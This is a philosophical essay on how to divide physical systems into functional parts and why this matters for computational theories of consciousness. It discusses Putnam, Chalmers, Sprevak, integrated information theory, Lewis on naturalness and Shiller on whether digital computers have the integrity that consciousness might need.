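The first bit is the same variable in both. It is 0 when the pointer is at north or east and 1 when it is at south or west. The variable we pair it with determines whether it depends on its own previous value or copies another part.

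We can't settle the matter by changing one part, leaving the other alone, and seeing what happens at the next tick, because each such experiment will confirm the division we used to design it. Under the first labelling, changing the first bit while keeping the second fixed means giving the wheel a half turn. Under the second labelling, it means a quarter turn, forward or backward depending on where the pointer is.

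The difference between a loop and a one-way chain matters to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that uses a quantity called Φ to measure how far a system forms a whole that is more than its parts. Any system without feedback has a Φ of zero. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, examine a machine with two parts that are each 0 or 1. At every step, the first part becomes 1 if both parts were 1, and the second becomes 1 if at least one of them was. Each part depends on the other, and Φ is above zero in every state. If we exchange the labels of states 01 and 11, we get a machine whose first part keeps its value forever, while the second still becomes 1 if either part was 1. This machine has no feedback between its parts, so its Φ is zero.

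Hanson and Walker infer that a measure of consciousness should not change when we merely relabel the states. They compare two machines with different wiring, so a defender of the theory can answer that the wiring is a real physical difference. The parts argument is harder to answer this way because both sets of labels apply to a single machine. The defender needs to explain which variables are the machine's real parts before asking how they are wired.

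### How many divisions there are

Suppose a system has 2*ᵏ* states and we want to divide it into *k* two-valued parts, so that each combination of values belongs to exactly one state. We can hand out the labels in (2*ᵏ*)! ways, but many of these give the same division. Exchanging 0 and 1 in a part doesn't change how that part groups the states, and we can do this in 2*ᵏ* ways. We can also list the parts in *k*! different orders. The number of different divisions is therefore

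> (2*ᵏ*)! / (2*ᵏ* · *k*!)

For four states this is 24/8, or 3. The wheel's third division pairs the bit that flips at every tick with the second bit from the loop, and influence between them again runs one way. Picard Marchetto and Richard (2021), in *Isomorphic Boolean networks and dense interaction graphs*, go through every labelling of this four-state cycle and find only two kinds of wiring, a loop and a one-way connection.

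The number of divisions rises quickly, to 840 for eight states and about 54 billion for sixteen. A workspace and five modules with only two possible values each would need 64 states, and we could divide those into six such parts in about 3 × 10⁸⁴ ways.

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) counts a slightly broader class of divisions, which he calls *factorizations*. A factorization of a set of states is a collection of variables, each with two or more values, such that every combination of values picks out exactly one state. Leaving the set undivided also counts. There are 4 factorizations for four states, 1,681 for eight and 181,880,899,201 for sixteen. The total for eight states consists of 840 divisions into three two-valued parts, 840 into a two-valued and a four-valued part, and one that leaves the set undivided.

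Garrabrant wanted to solve a related problem in statistics, which is how to infer variables from data as well as the causal relations between them. Judea Pearl's methods for inferring causes start with a given list of variables, and that list can be wrong, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom. In Garrabrant's framework, the variables in a factorization must be statistically independent, so data on how often a system is in each state could count against some factorizations. Such data don't help with the wheel, because the pointer spends a quarter of its time in each position, which makes the two bits statistically independent in all three factorizations.

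### The weak thesis

The counts support the *weak triviality thesis*, that we can divide almost any system into functional parts in very many ways. But different divisions can produce the same arrangement of parts. For example, we can divide a dial with eight positions into three two-valued parts in 840 ways, and in all of them each part keeps its value regardless of the others. An architectural criterion would therefore give the same result for all 840 divisions.

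The dial is a rare exception. Picard Marchetto and Richard prove that if a system has at least five two-valued parts, we can relabel its states so that every part depends on every part, including itself, unless the system never changes or goes to the same state from everywhere. They also prove that some other labelling always removes at least one of these dependencies. So apart from those two cases, every system with at least five two-valued parts has at least two different wiring diagrams.

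The weak thesis also holds for ordinary variables, not just peculiar ones such as "north or west". In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir gives the example of an electrical gate with two inputs and one output, all between 0 and 10 volts. We can read any voltage above 5 as 1 and everything else as 0, or we can put the dividing line at 2.5 volts.

| Inputs | Output | Read with the line at 5 volts | Read with the line at 2.5 volts |
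|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 5 volts | 5 to 10 volts | 1 | 1 |
| Both below 2.5 volts | 0 to 2.5 volts | 0 | 0 |
| Anything else | 2.5 to 5 volts | 0 | 1 |

If we draw the line between 0 and 1 at 5 volts, the device outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. If we draw it at 2.5 volts, the device outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Shagrir describes another device that is an AND gate on both readings. A chain of four gates that alternates the two devices performs AND four times on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He argues that we could use the same method to build a large machine that implements two different automata with the same number of gates.

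In this example, the boundaries between the parts are the same under both readings. Each gate is a separate object, and both readings group neighboring voltages together. But we can't tell from the hardware alone whether a gate computes AND or OR. Shagrir doesn't claim that every system is ambiguous in this way, since most gates have only two stable levels of output.

Both readings follow from a more detailed description with three voltage levels, and someone could insist that only this description matters. Shagrir calls that ad hoc when the subject is minds, because a person would then lose their mind if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states rather than two. The proposal faces a different problem with the wheel, because both divisions of the wheel follow from the plain cycle of four positions, and that description has no parts.

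### Why the strong thesis fails for a fixed set of states

The *strong triviality thesis* holds that we can divide almost any system into parts so that it has any functional arrangement. If it were true, a theory of consciousness that requires a workspace would rule out almost no system. But relabelling a system's states to divide it into parts can't change which state follows which. Picard Marchetto and Richard note that every labelling therefore has the same number of states that lead back to themselves, the same number and length of cycles, and the same time to reach a cycle.

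The wheel has a single cycle of four states, so we can never divide it into two parts that each flip on their own. Such parts would go from 00 to 11 and back, or from 01 to 10 and back, which makes two cycles of two states each.

Sometimes the wiring is fixed as well. Suppose we replace the wheel with one that has only three positions, plus an "off" state that it never leaves unless something outside moves it. This device also has four states and three divisions into two-valued parts, but in all three divisions each part depends on the other, so no choice of labels removes the loop. A test from Hanson and Walker explains why. A one-way division needs a part whose next value doesn't depend on the others, which requires splitting the states into two equal halves so that the states within each half all lead to the same half at the next step. For the four-position wheel, north and south form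 one half and east and west the other. For the new device, one half would have to contain "off" and one of the three positions. At the next step, "off" leads back to itself while the position leads to the other half, so no such split exists.

Relabelling is also a poor way to produce parts that work largely on their own, as the modules of global workspace theory should. Picard Marchetto and Richard construct systems of any size in which a small set of states lead to one state and every other state leads to itself. However we divide such a system into *n* two-valued parts, there are at least *n*²/9 dependencies among them. With 90 parts, each depends on at least ten parts on average, possibly including itself.

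*On the Dynamics of Bounded-Degree Automata Networks* (Aracena, Bridoux and colleagues, 2025) shows that sparse wiring is unusual, at least for reversible systems, in which no two states have the same successor. The lengths of a reversible system's cycles determine everything about it except the labels of its states. For systems with twenty two-valued parts, the paper's formula gives more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ possible lists of cycle lengths, but there are fewer than 10⁷⁰ ways to connect twenty such parts so that each depends on at most two of them. Almost none of these systems can therefore be divided into parts with such sparse wiring.

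The answer for a particular system can be hard to find. One example is a wheel made of *n* two-valued parts that passes through all 2*ⁿ* positions in turn. Aracena and colleagues leave open whether some fixed number of dependencies per part is enough however large the wheel is. With three or more parts, at least one part must depend on three. But if one position is taken off the wheel and made an "off" state, two dependencies per part are enough for a wheel of any size. With seven positions and an "off" state, for example, the first part copies the third, the third copies the second, and the second becomes 1 if exactly one of the first and third was 1.

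### What extra states make possible

These limits apply when each combination of values stands for exactly one state. Putnam's method, however, let many total states stand for one formal state. If we allow that here too, many of the limits disappear.

Suppose we attach a two-position dial to the four-position wheel, which gives eight total states. Let the first part be 0 when the pointer is at north or south and 1 when it is at east or west. Let the second part equal the first when the dial is at 1 and the opposite of the first when the dial is at 2. Both parts now flip at every tick, and neither depends on the other. The wheel alone could not provide two such independent parts, yet the dial does nothing, and the second part is neither the dial nor the wheel.

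More detail can also remove a loop. The pointer with an "off" state had to be a loop because we treated "off" as a single state. But when somebody switches a real device off, the pointer presumably stays where it was, so there are three ways to be off and six states in total. The device then has an on/off switch that keeps its own value, and a pointer that moves only when the switch is on. Influence runs only from the switch to the pointer. Hanson and Walker cite a theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes that such a one-way system exists for every finite automaton, though it may need more states than the original.

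The devices that repaired Putnam's proof, together with the collapse result, therefore support much of the strong thesis. Any system with a clock and a dial has the components of every CSA without inputs, and any system with an input memory and a dial has the components of every CSA whose input-output behavior it shares. If a robot behaves as a robot with a workspace would and also keeps a record of its inputs, some grouping of its total states counts as a workspace, another counts as a perception module, and so on.

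Here the argument depends on states whose only role in the system is to record what has happened, and a functionalist can reasonably object to that. The objection doesn't apply to the weak thesis, because the two divisions of the wheel use no clock, dial or memory beyond the wheel itself, and every combination of values stands for a single position. Someone who finds a good reason to exclude states that only keep records still has to decide whether the wheel contains a loop.

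### How many parts a system can have

If functional parts must be independent, meaning that every combination of their values is possible, then a system with finitely many states cannot have arbitrarily many of them, though people sometimes put the worry that way. With *k* two-valued parts there are 2*ᵏ* combinations, and each needs at least one total state. So a system with *N* states has at most log₂ *N* such parts, which means at most 19 for a system with a million states.

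Garrabrant's definition sets a stricter limit because each combination of values must pick out exactly one state. The numbers of values the parts can take must therefore multiply to *N*, so there can't be more parts than *N* has prime factors, counting repeats. Twelve states allow at most three parts, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. Sixteen states have more than 181 billion factorizations, but seventeen can't be divided at all because 17 is prime.

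It is hard to believe that one additional state could make so much difference to whether a physical object has parts. The vending machine's three amounts of credit also can't be factored into several parts, because three is prime, yet the machine plainly has two registers. The definition goes wrong here because it requires every combination of register values to occur, and the registers are never both at 1 in normal use.

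If we drop the independence requirement altogether, the number of parts becomes very large again. A set of *N* states has 2*ᴺ*⁻¹ − 1 different two-valued variables, which is over half a million for twenty states. The three amounts of credit have three such variables, *A*, *B* and the credit detector *C*. But anyone who knows *A* and *B* can work out *C*, so counting *C* as a part adds no information about the machine.

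Continuous systems have no such limit. Suppose a pointer moves smoothly around a dial, and we write its position as a binary number between 0 and 1. Each digit after the point is a two-valued variable, and every combination of digits corresponds to some position, so a single pointer has as many independent two-valued parts as we like. Shagrir mentions a use of this idea by Cristopher Moore, who showed in 1990 that a particle bouncing between suitably shaped mirrors can carry out any computation, with the computer's entire memory stored in the digits of the particle's position.

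We could try to exclude such parts by requiring the sorting itself to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the total state never makes a variable jump. This rules out two-valued parts for a system that can move smoothly between any two of its states, because a variable with only the values 0 and 1 has to jump between them. The requirement still allows parts with a continuous range of values, but it limits their number. Without it, we could split one number into two by giving the odd-numbered decimal digits to one part and the even-numbered digits to the other. But 0.4999 would then give 0.49 and 0.99, while 0.5000 would give 0.50 and 0.00, so the second part would jump from 0.99 to 0.00. A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer implies that a system whose states we describe with *d* independent numbers has at most *d* independent continuous parts.

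This limit on the number of parts is still very high for ordinary objects. Classical physics uses three numbers for each particle's position and three for its momentum, so even a speck of dust has room for far more parts than any theory of consciousness requires. Continuity also restricts only the number of parts. If *x* and *y* describe a system, *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* describe it just as completely and vary just as smoothly, but the rules governing the second pair can have different dependencies.

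## Causal independence and separate location as tests of real parts

Chalmers requires each component of a CSA to occupy its own region, meaning that all the physical differences that change a component's value must lie in that region. In a vending machine with two registers, the differences that make *A* 0 or 1 lie in one register, and those that make *B* 0 or 1 lie in the other. The box that only keeps a list of coins doesn't meet this requirement.

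A test of location alone would not exclude the wheel with a pointer, which we divided into two bits in more than one way. Because the wheel is rigid, a mark on its hub and a mark on its rim both show its position. Someone could therefore read the first bit off the hub and the second off the rim, which would put the bits in different regions. But nobody can turn the hub without also turning the rim, unless they break the wheel. Although all four combinations of bit values occur, only four of the sixteen combinations of hub and rim positions do.

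So Chalmers also needs the components to vary independently. Any physical condition that gives one component its value must be able to occur with any physical condition of the others, and the system must then still follow the automaton's rules. Call this *full recombination*. The wheel fails this test, so it doesn't have two parts, but a counter built from two separate switches passes, even if it goes through the same four states in the same order. The counter's wiring determines whether its switches form a loop.

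### A machine that outgrows the universe

Someone might try to rescue the list-keeping box by giving it two copies of the list in separate compartments, with *A* read off the first copy and *B* off the second. Suppose we tamper with the box so that the first list contains one 5-cent coin and the second contains one 10-cent coin. *A* is 0 because the first list doesn't total 10 cents, and *B* is 0 because the second doesn't total 5, so the box counts as holding no credit. If a customer then inserts 5 cents, the first list becomes "5, 5", which makes *A* 1, and the second becomes "10, 5", which leaves *B* at 0. The box now counts as holding 10 cents of credit, although the customer has paid only 5.

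Chalmers gives the general reason why this fails. If each component only records its own past and the inputs, the next state of the first component can't depend on the present states of the others, though the automaton's rules nearly always require that it does. A successful imitation needs every component to record all the others as well. For three components holding the strings *a*, *b* and *c*, with input *I*, each step would have to go like this:

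> [*a*, *b*, *c*] → [*abcI*, *abcI*, *abcI*]

After one step, we can tell from any string exactly which combination of strings came before it. We can then assign each new string whatever value the automaton requires. This works even under full recombination, because an unusual mixture of old strings produces a new string that we haven't already assigned a value.

The drawback is that the strings grow very quickly. Each becomes at least three times as long at every step, so after 100 steps it is at least 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times its original length. More generally, if a system has *n* components with *k* possible values each, each component needs room for *kⁿ* values after one step and for *k* to the power *n*² after two. Chalmers estimates that an imitation of a brain would reach the boundaries of the universe within a fraction of a second.

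A machine like Moore's bouncing particle, which stores its memory in the digits of its position, might never have to grow, but it would need some 10⁴⁷ correct digits after 100 steps. The slightest disturbance would scramble nearly all of them, so the machine would lack the reliable transitions that the strong conditionals require.

Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system implements a complex CSA by this trick. He still thinks that the exploding machine shouldn't count as an implementation, and that his definition is imperfect because it counts the machine as one. How much this matters depends on the link between computation and mind. If the right computation guarantees a mind only by a law of nature, a physically impossible machine is no counterexample. If the link is supposed to hold by logical necessity, even a physically impossible giant machine would have a mind, provided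 it is logically possible.

He suggests two repairs but develops neither. One would require a uniform causal mechanism behind each formal transition, and the other would require the states to be causally relevant to what the system does. The prime tester is again a problem for the causal relevance requirement, because its calculations never affect its output. The uniformity requirement has a different problem. The exploding machine performs the same physical operation at every step, joining strings, but the enormous collection of strings that we count as a single value is not uniform. A uniformity requirement would therefore have to restrict how we group physical states, which the move to CSAs was meant to make unnecessary.

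### Components that move or share a place

The region rule also excludes machines it should admit. Chalmers himself gives the example of virtual memory. A program may keep its running total at one fixed virtual address while the operating system moves the bits around the hardware and keeps a table of where they are. No region holds the running total throughout, so on a strict reading of the rule the total isn't a component of the computer.

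Chalmers considers loosening the rule, but he also describes a two-stage definition that keeps it. First, the computer implements a large CSA whose components are the memory cells and the table, each in its own region. Second, a purely mathematical relation connects this large CSA to the smaller one the programmer had in mind. Under this relation, the running total is the value in the cell whose address the table lists for it.

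This works only if we limit the mathematical relations allowed in the second stage. Otherwise we would readmit the components from the collapse result, which were also derived from a mapping by a purely mathematical definition. Looking up an address seems less problematic, because the complete value is stored in some cell and we only have to find it. But allowing the second stage only to select values, and not to calculate them, seems too strict. A computer that encrypts its memory would fail this test, and its running total seems as real as any other computer's.

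In *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, Sprevak (2012) adds cases in which several components share a place. Radio stations fill the same room with signals, and a receiver separates them by frequency. Some early computers stored bits as pulses traveling through the same tube of mercury and distinguished them by timing. A system could use either method to store the components of a CSA, so separate parts don't need separate regions.

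This is convincing, but once we accept frequencies as parts, ordinary objects acquire more divisions. Take two identical pendulums joined by a light spring. Let *x* and *y* be their angles, with *a* standing for the pull of gravity and *b* for the strength of the spring. For small swings, their accelerations are:

> *x*″ = −*ax* − *b*(*x* − *y*)
>
> *y*″ = −*ay* − *b*(*y* − *x*)

Each pendulum affects the other. But if we add the two equations and then subtract one from the other, we get rules for the sum *s* = *x* + *y* and the difference *d* = *x* − *y*:

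> *s*″ = −*as*
>
> *d*″ = −(*a* + 2*b*)*d*

The sum and the difference each oscillate at their own frequency, and neither affects the other. The system has two parts that form a loop if we divide it by location, but two parts that don't interact if we divide it by frequency, as a radio does. The region rule would favor the pendulums, but we have just seen a good reason not to insist on that rule.

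### Whether separate regions are enough

Sprevak's most serious objection is that the region rule fails even at its main purpose, which is to block triviality. He agrees with Chalmers that the components must be independent, but denies that being in separate regions makes them independent.

1. Choose as many regions of a rock as the CSA has components, and make sure that they border on one another.
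2. Each region is an open physical system, so Putnam's method lets us treat its successive states as any sequence of formal states we like.
3. Treat whatever crosses the borders as the regions' inputs and outputs, and group these physical influences as freely as the internal states.
4. Choose the groupings so that the regions together go through the states that the CSA prescribes.

The rock now has a separate region for every component. It matches only one run of the CSA, but Sprevak says it isn't hard to modify the construction so that the transitions also hold counterfactually.

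That last step looks harder than he suggests. Suppose a region must respond correctly to every state its neighbor could have been in. If the neighbor's states fall into arbitrary groups, the region can't do this unless the border passes on nearly everything about the neighbor's condition. The region then has to store all of that, and its own neighbors have to store what it has stored, which leads again to the exploding machine. The neighbor could instead pass on only the value that matters, but a rock whose regions did this reliably would really be doing the computation. So Sprevak's construction shows that requiring separate regions is useless without strong conditionals, but the requirement still excludes the rock when it is combined with strong conditionals and full recombination.

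### Buckets with regions and brains that age

Godfrey-Smith maintains that his bucket argument also applies to combinatorial automata, and Schiller agrees that its structure carries over. We would divide the bucket into regions and sort the states of each region separately, instead of sorting the total states of all the water. For the vending machine, we might sort the states of the left half by the value that *A* should have after the coins inserted so far, and those of the right half by the value that *B* should have. Both halves would then have the right values for every sequence of coins that a customer might insert.

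In correspondence with Godfrey-Smith, Chalmers answered by insisting on full recombination. Every state of the left half that counts as *A* = 1 has to work with every state of the right half, whether it counts as *B* = 0 or *B* = 1. The bucket can't meet this condition, for the same reason that the box with two lists didn't. If the left half is in the state that follows a 5-cent coin and the right half is in the state that follows a 10-cent coin, the water will produce ripples that aren't in the designer's catalog.

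Godfrey-Smith thinks that this requirement is too strong because brains age, which was also a problem for Schiller's swapping test. A brain whose parts develop together could surely implement one CSA throughout its life, even if its young parts would not work with its old ones. If full recombination were necessary, an aging brain might implement hardly any CSA for long.

We might answer him by weakening the requirement, asking for recombination only among conditions the system could have reached from a common starting point a moment earlier, before its parts had time to adapt to one another. A brain might pass this test. Your left hemisphere could presumably be doing what it would do if you had heard a knock at the door while your right hemisphere does what it is doing now in silence, even if the result is a little odd. The box with two lists still fails, because its lists differed by a single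 coin. But we would have to decide how long a moment is, and parts of a brain that learn quickly may come to depend on each other's recent history. Chalmers's test therefore separates brains from buckets fairly well, but it doesn't define exactly what a part is.

### What a list of variables leaves out

Even if we knew which components a system had, we might not know what *kind* they were, as another of Sprevak's objections shows. The objection concerns Chalmers's claim that his account of CSAs can serve as a general account of implementation, because we can redescribe any other computational design as a CSA and then apply his definition.

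Sprevak uses the example of a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a head that moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. We can describe it as a CSA with one component for the state of the head and one for each square of the tape. The two machines solve the same problems, but the Turing machine keeps its control mechanism, the head, separate from the data on its tape, while in the CSA both are entries in a list. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head also has to pass over the squares in between, whereas any component of a CSA may depend directly on any other.

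We could label some components "control" and others "data", and forbid long jumps. Sprevak replies that every design would need different labels, and that labels suited to a Turing machine would distort other designs. He mentions ACT-R, a model of human cognition with modules, buffers and separate stores for facts and procedures, and MOSAIC, a model of motor control that runs continuously instead of step by step. If the CSA included labels for every design, they would make up most of the account of implementation.

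He wants the physical system to reflect such differences, for instance by using one type of hardware for the head and another for the tape. That goes too far, since ordinary computers store instructions and data in the same memory. He is right, though, that an independence test can't identify a component as a store or a controller. This matters for architectural criteria because a workspace has to be more than a variable that many others depend on.

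Sprevak's remaining objection is about the mapping from physical to formal states. If mappings depend on minds, a theory that uses them to explain minds is circular. If they are relations between physical things and mathematical objects, the theory seems committed to the existence of mathematical objects, which many philosophers reject. Sprevak concedes that other fields share this problem but denies that this makes it harmless. The objection seems less urgent than the others, because we also assign numbers to masses, and we can conclude that a stone was heavy before there were people without settling whether numbers exist.

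He suggests defining independent components by what a system's physical features represent. Chalmers wanted to leave representation out of the definition because he considers the concept poorly understood. Anyone who shares Chalmers's reluctance but accepts the radio example needs a causal test of independence that doesn't mention place.

### Separate handles

The philosopher James Woodward's work on causation suggests one. He explains what it is for one variable to cause another by asking what would happen under an *intervention*, an outside change to the first variable that could affect the second only by way of the first. Applied to parts, the idea is that two variables belong to separate parts if there is a physical handle for each that changes it and leaves the other alone. (The other may of course change later, as an effect.)

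This test gives sensible results where the region rule doesn't. An engineer can change one radio station's signal without changing the others, and a program can overwrite its running total wherever the bits are stored. The test also explains what is wrong with the credit detector *C* in the vending machine. The machine never sets registers *A* and *B* both to 1 in normal use, but a technician with a probe could. No technician could set *A* to 1 and *C* to 0, because the machine would then have both 10 cents of credit and no credit.

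The wheel is more awkward because both divisions pass. A half turn is a handle for the first bit of its binary labelling. To change only the second bit, we have to exchange north with east and south with west, so the direction in which we turn the wheel depends on where the pointer is. We might disallow handles that need this information, but we could also flip the wheel over about a line from northeast to southwest, which makes the same exchange from any position. Flipping it about the line from northwest to southeast exchanges north with west and east with south. These two flips are separate handles for the bits of the *other* labelling, the one that makes the wheel a loop.

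A stricter test is whether we can interfere with the rule that one part follows, not just with its present value. Peter Menzies argued in 2012 that philosophers' accounts of mechanisms had lacked an explicit requirement of this kind, which he called a modularity constraint, and he applied it to explanations in cognitive psychology. In a counter made of two switches, we can jam one switch and the other will still follow its own rule. The wheel has no comparable fault. If the second bit of its binary labelling were stuck and the first still followed its rule, the pointer would have to stay put at north and south but jump back and forth between east and west. Ordinary damage to a wheel, such as a jammed axle, stops both bits at once.

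Modularity therefore agrees with Chalmers about the wheel and allows parts that share a region, but it doesn't settle the case of the pendulums. We can push or hold one pendulum while the other continues to follow its own rule, so *x* and *y* pass. *s* and *d* pass too, because a sideways jolt to the frame pushes both pendulums equally and changes only *s*, while a squeeze on the spring changes only *d*. We can even interfere with the rules for *s* and *d* separately. If the frame can slide a little, friction under it slows the pendulums' swinging together, while friction inside the spring slows only their swinging in opposite directions.

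A jolt to the frame leaves the difference between the angles unchanged however we divide the system. But whether the jolt changes one part or two depends on whether we have already taken *s* and *d*, or *x* and *y*, to be the parts. So the interventionist test can reject a proposed division, but it can't choose between two divisions whose parts can each be changed separately. Preferring interventions that act on a small region would favor *x* and *y*, but it would also bring back the region rule and its problem with radio signals. An interventionist may instead say that both divisions are real. A theory that makes consciousness depend on loops between parts would then give two answers for the same pair of pendulums.

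### Splitting a quantum system

Physicists face a version of this problem in quantum mechanics, where dividing a system into subsystems means writing its space of possible states as a product of smaller spaces. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and for the same overall state, the subsystems may be entangled (correlated in a way that no classical objects can be) in one split and unentangled in another. In 2004, Paolo Zanardi, Daniel Lidar and Seth Lloyd argued that the operations and measurements available to an experimenter determine the split.

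In 2019, Jordan Cotler, Geoffrey Penington and Daniel Ranard proposed a criterion that doesn't mention experimenters. They required interactions to be local, so that each subsystem interacts directly with only a few others. Most possible laws of evolution don't allow any division into subsystems that meets this requirement. They argued that when such a division exists, the system's energy levels almost always determine a single local description.

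Cristi Stoica objects that this fixes only the pattern of interactions. If we transform a suitable split the same way the system changes over time, we get another split with exactly the same pattern. But relative to the new split, the present state of the world looks like its state at some other time. The law therefore doesn't determine which split corresponds to the objects we see around us.

In 2014, Max Tegmark connected this problem to consciousness by asking why conscious observers perceive a world of objects in space and not, for example, one divided by frequency. He proposed that conscious matter must be well integrated internally and fairly independent of its surroundings. But he found that independence can't be the only criterion, because if we divide the universe into parts that are as independent as possible, nothing in any of them ever changes.

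## Naturalness, simplicity and purpose as tests of real parts

The causal tests left two good divisions of the pendulums and put no limit on how jumbled a grouping may be. Many people object more directly that the strange groupings are unnatural. The total states that make up Putnam's state *a* may have nothing in common except that the rock went through them in the odd-numbered minutes. Chalmers requires the difference between natural and unnatural states to be objective, and he doubts that any objective difference can rule out the strange groupings. So anyone who dismisses a division as unnatural has to explain naturalness without relying on human habits of classification.

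### Newman's objection and Lewis's answer

The problem is older than computers. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things or relations are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge.

Take a family of seven people, some of whom are parents of others. Put seven spoons on a table and name each spoon after a member of the family. Now say that one spoon "outranks" another whenever the first spoon's namesake is a parent of the second's. The spoons have exactly the structure of the family. The same trick works for any relation *R* on any collection. If *f* pairs its members one to one with the members of another collection, we can define a relation *R*′ on the second collection:

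> *f*(*x*) stands in *R*′ to *f*(*y*) if and only if *x* stands in *R* to *y*

If every set of pairs counts as a relation, any collection of the right size has any structure we like. In that case, when we learn that the world has a certain structure, we learn only how many things it contains. Russell wrote to Newman and admitted the mistake.

Functionalists are in a better position than Russell because they specify the relations. Block's toy theory defines pain in terms of states, the first of which pin pricks *cause*, and "cause" has its ordinary meaning. We can't make one state of a rock cause another by decree, as we could make one spoon outrank another. But the definition still lets us choose what counts as a state, and that freedom was enough to collapse CSAs into FSAs.

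In an argument related to Newman's objection, Putnam claimed that almost any theory comes out true if we interpret its words suitably, provided the world contains enough things. The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1984, using a distinction from his 1983 paper. In one sense, there is a property for every collection of things, so any two things share infinitely many properties. But a small minority of properties are *perfectly natural*. Things that share one of these properties really resemble each other, and the perfectly natural properties together are just enough to describe the world completely. Mass and charge are plausible examples. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Lewis held that when several interpretations of a word fit our use of it equally well, the word refers to the most natural candidate.

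Putnam thought he could treat any such proposal as more theory to be interpreted. On his view, "Our words refer to natural properties" is one more sentence in our theory, and a strange interpretation can make it true by reinterpreting "natural". Lewis replied that the properties must *be* natural, and that it isn't enough for some interpretation to make the sentence true. A functionalist can likewise require that the parts be natural. This requirement limits which matches to the machine table count, rather than adding a row to the table that a gerrymandered match could also satisfy.

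### Are modules natural enough?

On Lewis's scale, a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of basic physics, so the modules of global workspace theory rank low. A definition of "remembers a telephone number" in terms of mass, charge and position would be extremely long. "Weighs one gram or carries one unit of charge" is short, so it should be far more natural than remembering, although the things that fit it need have nothing interesting in common. If we set the minimum naturalness for real parts low enough to include a memory, we also include an enormous number of pointless groupings with short definitions.

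We could instead use a relative test, on which a division needn't be very natural as long as it isn't much less natural than the relevant alternatives. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, mentions both options. (Derek Shiller is not the Schiller who proposed the swapping test.) The relative test works well for Putnam's rock, because any definition of *a* has to specify the rock's condition in enormous detail, whereas "warmer than 20 degrees" sorts the rock's states in a few words.

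The relative version is less helpful with the wheel. Both bits of the loop labelling group neighboring positions, such as north with east, whereas the second bit of the binary labelling groups opposite ones. If resemblance means closeness, the loop is the more natural division. But opposite positions share an axis, and which axis the pointer lies on is as simple a geometrical fact as which half of the dial it is in.

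With the pendulums, the sum *s* and the difference *d* each take one step of arithmetic to define from the angles *x* and *y*. But if we start from *s* and *d*, *x* is half of *s* + *d* and *y* is half of *s* − *d*, so each pair is about as easy to define from the other. If the positions of individual objects are more basic than their sums, *x* and *y* are simpler by one step, which is a very small difference for the presence of a mind to depend on.

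Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2004 that the properties responsible for resemblance and causal power come from every level of science, not just from physics. On this view, attention and memory can be natural because psychologists explain so much with them, so their distance from physics is no longer a problem. But the view is hard to apply to a new kind of system. We would need a successful psychology of that system before we could say which of its divisions are natural, and psychologists would have to assume some division to develop one.

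### What a restriction costs functionalists

Godfrey-Smith concluded from his bucket example that functionalists must restrict which total states can be grouped together. He adds, in a passage that Schiller quotes, that functionalists often *want* weak requirements because of multiple realizability and the supposed autonomy of high-level descriptions. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) summarize the argument behind this wish, which is that multiple realization prevents us from identifying kinds of mental state with kinds of brain state. Its supporters treat this as a model of how psychology and other sciences can be independent of physics.

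How much functionalists give up by accepting such a restriction depends on its scope. If all states that count as pain had to resemble one another physically, human pain and the pain of a Martian with silicon insides could not be the same state. Functionalists would then return to roughly the view they wanted to replace, that pain is a particular kind of brain state. But they can apply the restriction to one system at a time, so that human pains need only resemble other human pains, and Martian pains other Martian pains. This excludes the bucket, whose six "empty" states have little in common physically, and still allows multiple realization across species.

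Even the milder restriction has problems. After a stroke like the one in the objection to the swapping test, the states that play the role of pain may no longer resemble the earlier ones, but we would hardly say that the patient has stopped feeling pain. Functional descriptions also lose much of their autonomy, because showing that a system has the functional organization now requires examining what its states are physically, as well as showing that they have the right causes and effects. And according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even nonphysical states could satisfy functional definitions, but it is hard to see how states of a soul could have a place on a scale that begins with mass and charge.

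### Integrity in brains and computers

Shiller uses several imaginary machines to show why a restriction is hard to avoid. The most useful here is the Number Mapper, a computer with three registers and a table. Its designers assign an arbitrary number to each possible total state of a human brain, each perceptual input and each behavioral output. The first register holds the number for the current input, and the second holds the number for the current brain state. At each step, the machine looks up this pair in the table, then writes the number for the next brain state into the second register and the number for the resulting behavior into the third.

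The table would not fit into the visible universe. But the machine has the right successor for every state and input, so it satisfies the strong conditionals, and it behaves exactly as a person would. We can also find any neuron in the machine. Neuron 5,000 is firing whenever the second register holds one of the countless numbers that stand for a brain in which neuron 5,000 is firing. Since the designers chose the numbers arbitrarily, the bit patterns of these numbers have nothing else in common.

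Another machine consists of a wall of frozen brains, one for every state a human brain can be in, and a pointer that a computer moves from each brain to its proper successor. Its parts do look like neurons, but we have to check where the pointer is to find out what a given neuron is doing, and the frozen neurons themselves never do anything.

Shiller thinks these machines lack *integrity*, which requires the physical conditions responsible for a part and its states to belong together. A part should have some unity apart from the role it plays. He regards naturalness, separate regions and purposes as different ways of requiring this unity.

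He then looks for integrity in the computers that run artificial neural networks. He compares a brain to an army and a computer to a corporation. A satellite photograph shows a good deal about an army's condition, and a brain scan shows something about a brain's. But finding out how a corporation is doing requires reading contracts and accounts in many places, and a computer's memory is similar. Its cells hold undifferentiated bits, and whether these stand for text, a number or an address depends on the program that uses them, which is itself more bits stored elsewhere. The network may also occupy different cells each time it runs. In one hypothetical arrangement, the machine picks the processor for the next layer only when it needs one, so while it is working on one layer there is no fact yet about where the next one will be.

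Shiller also points out that stored data are passive. Neurons stimulate one another directly, while the numbers that represent a network's activity change only when a processor fetches and updates them.

He admits that the case for each of these requirements is fairly weak if it rests on integrity alone. Overall, he concludes that current computers are unsuitable for building systems that are *unambiguously* conscious, but that a different design might be more suitable.

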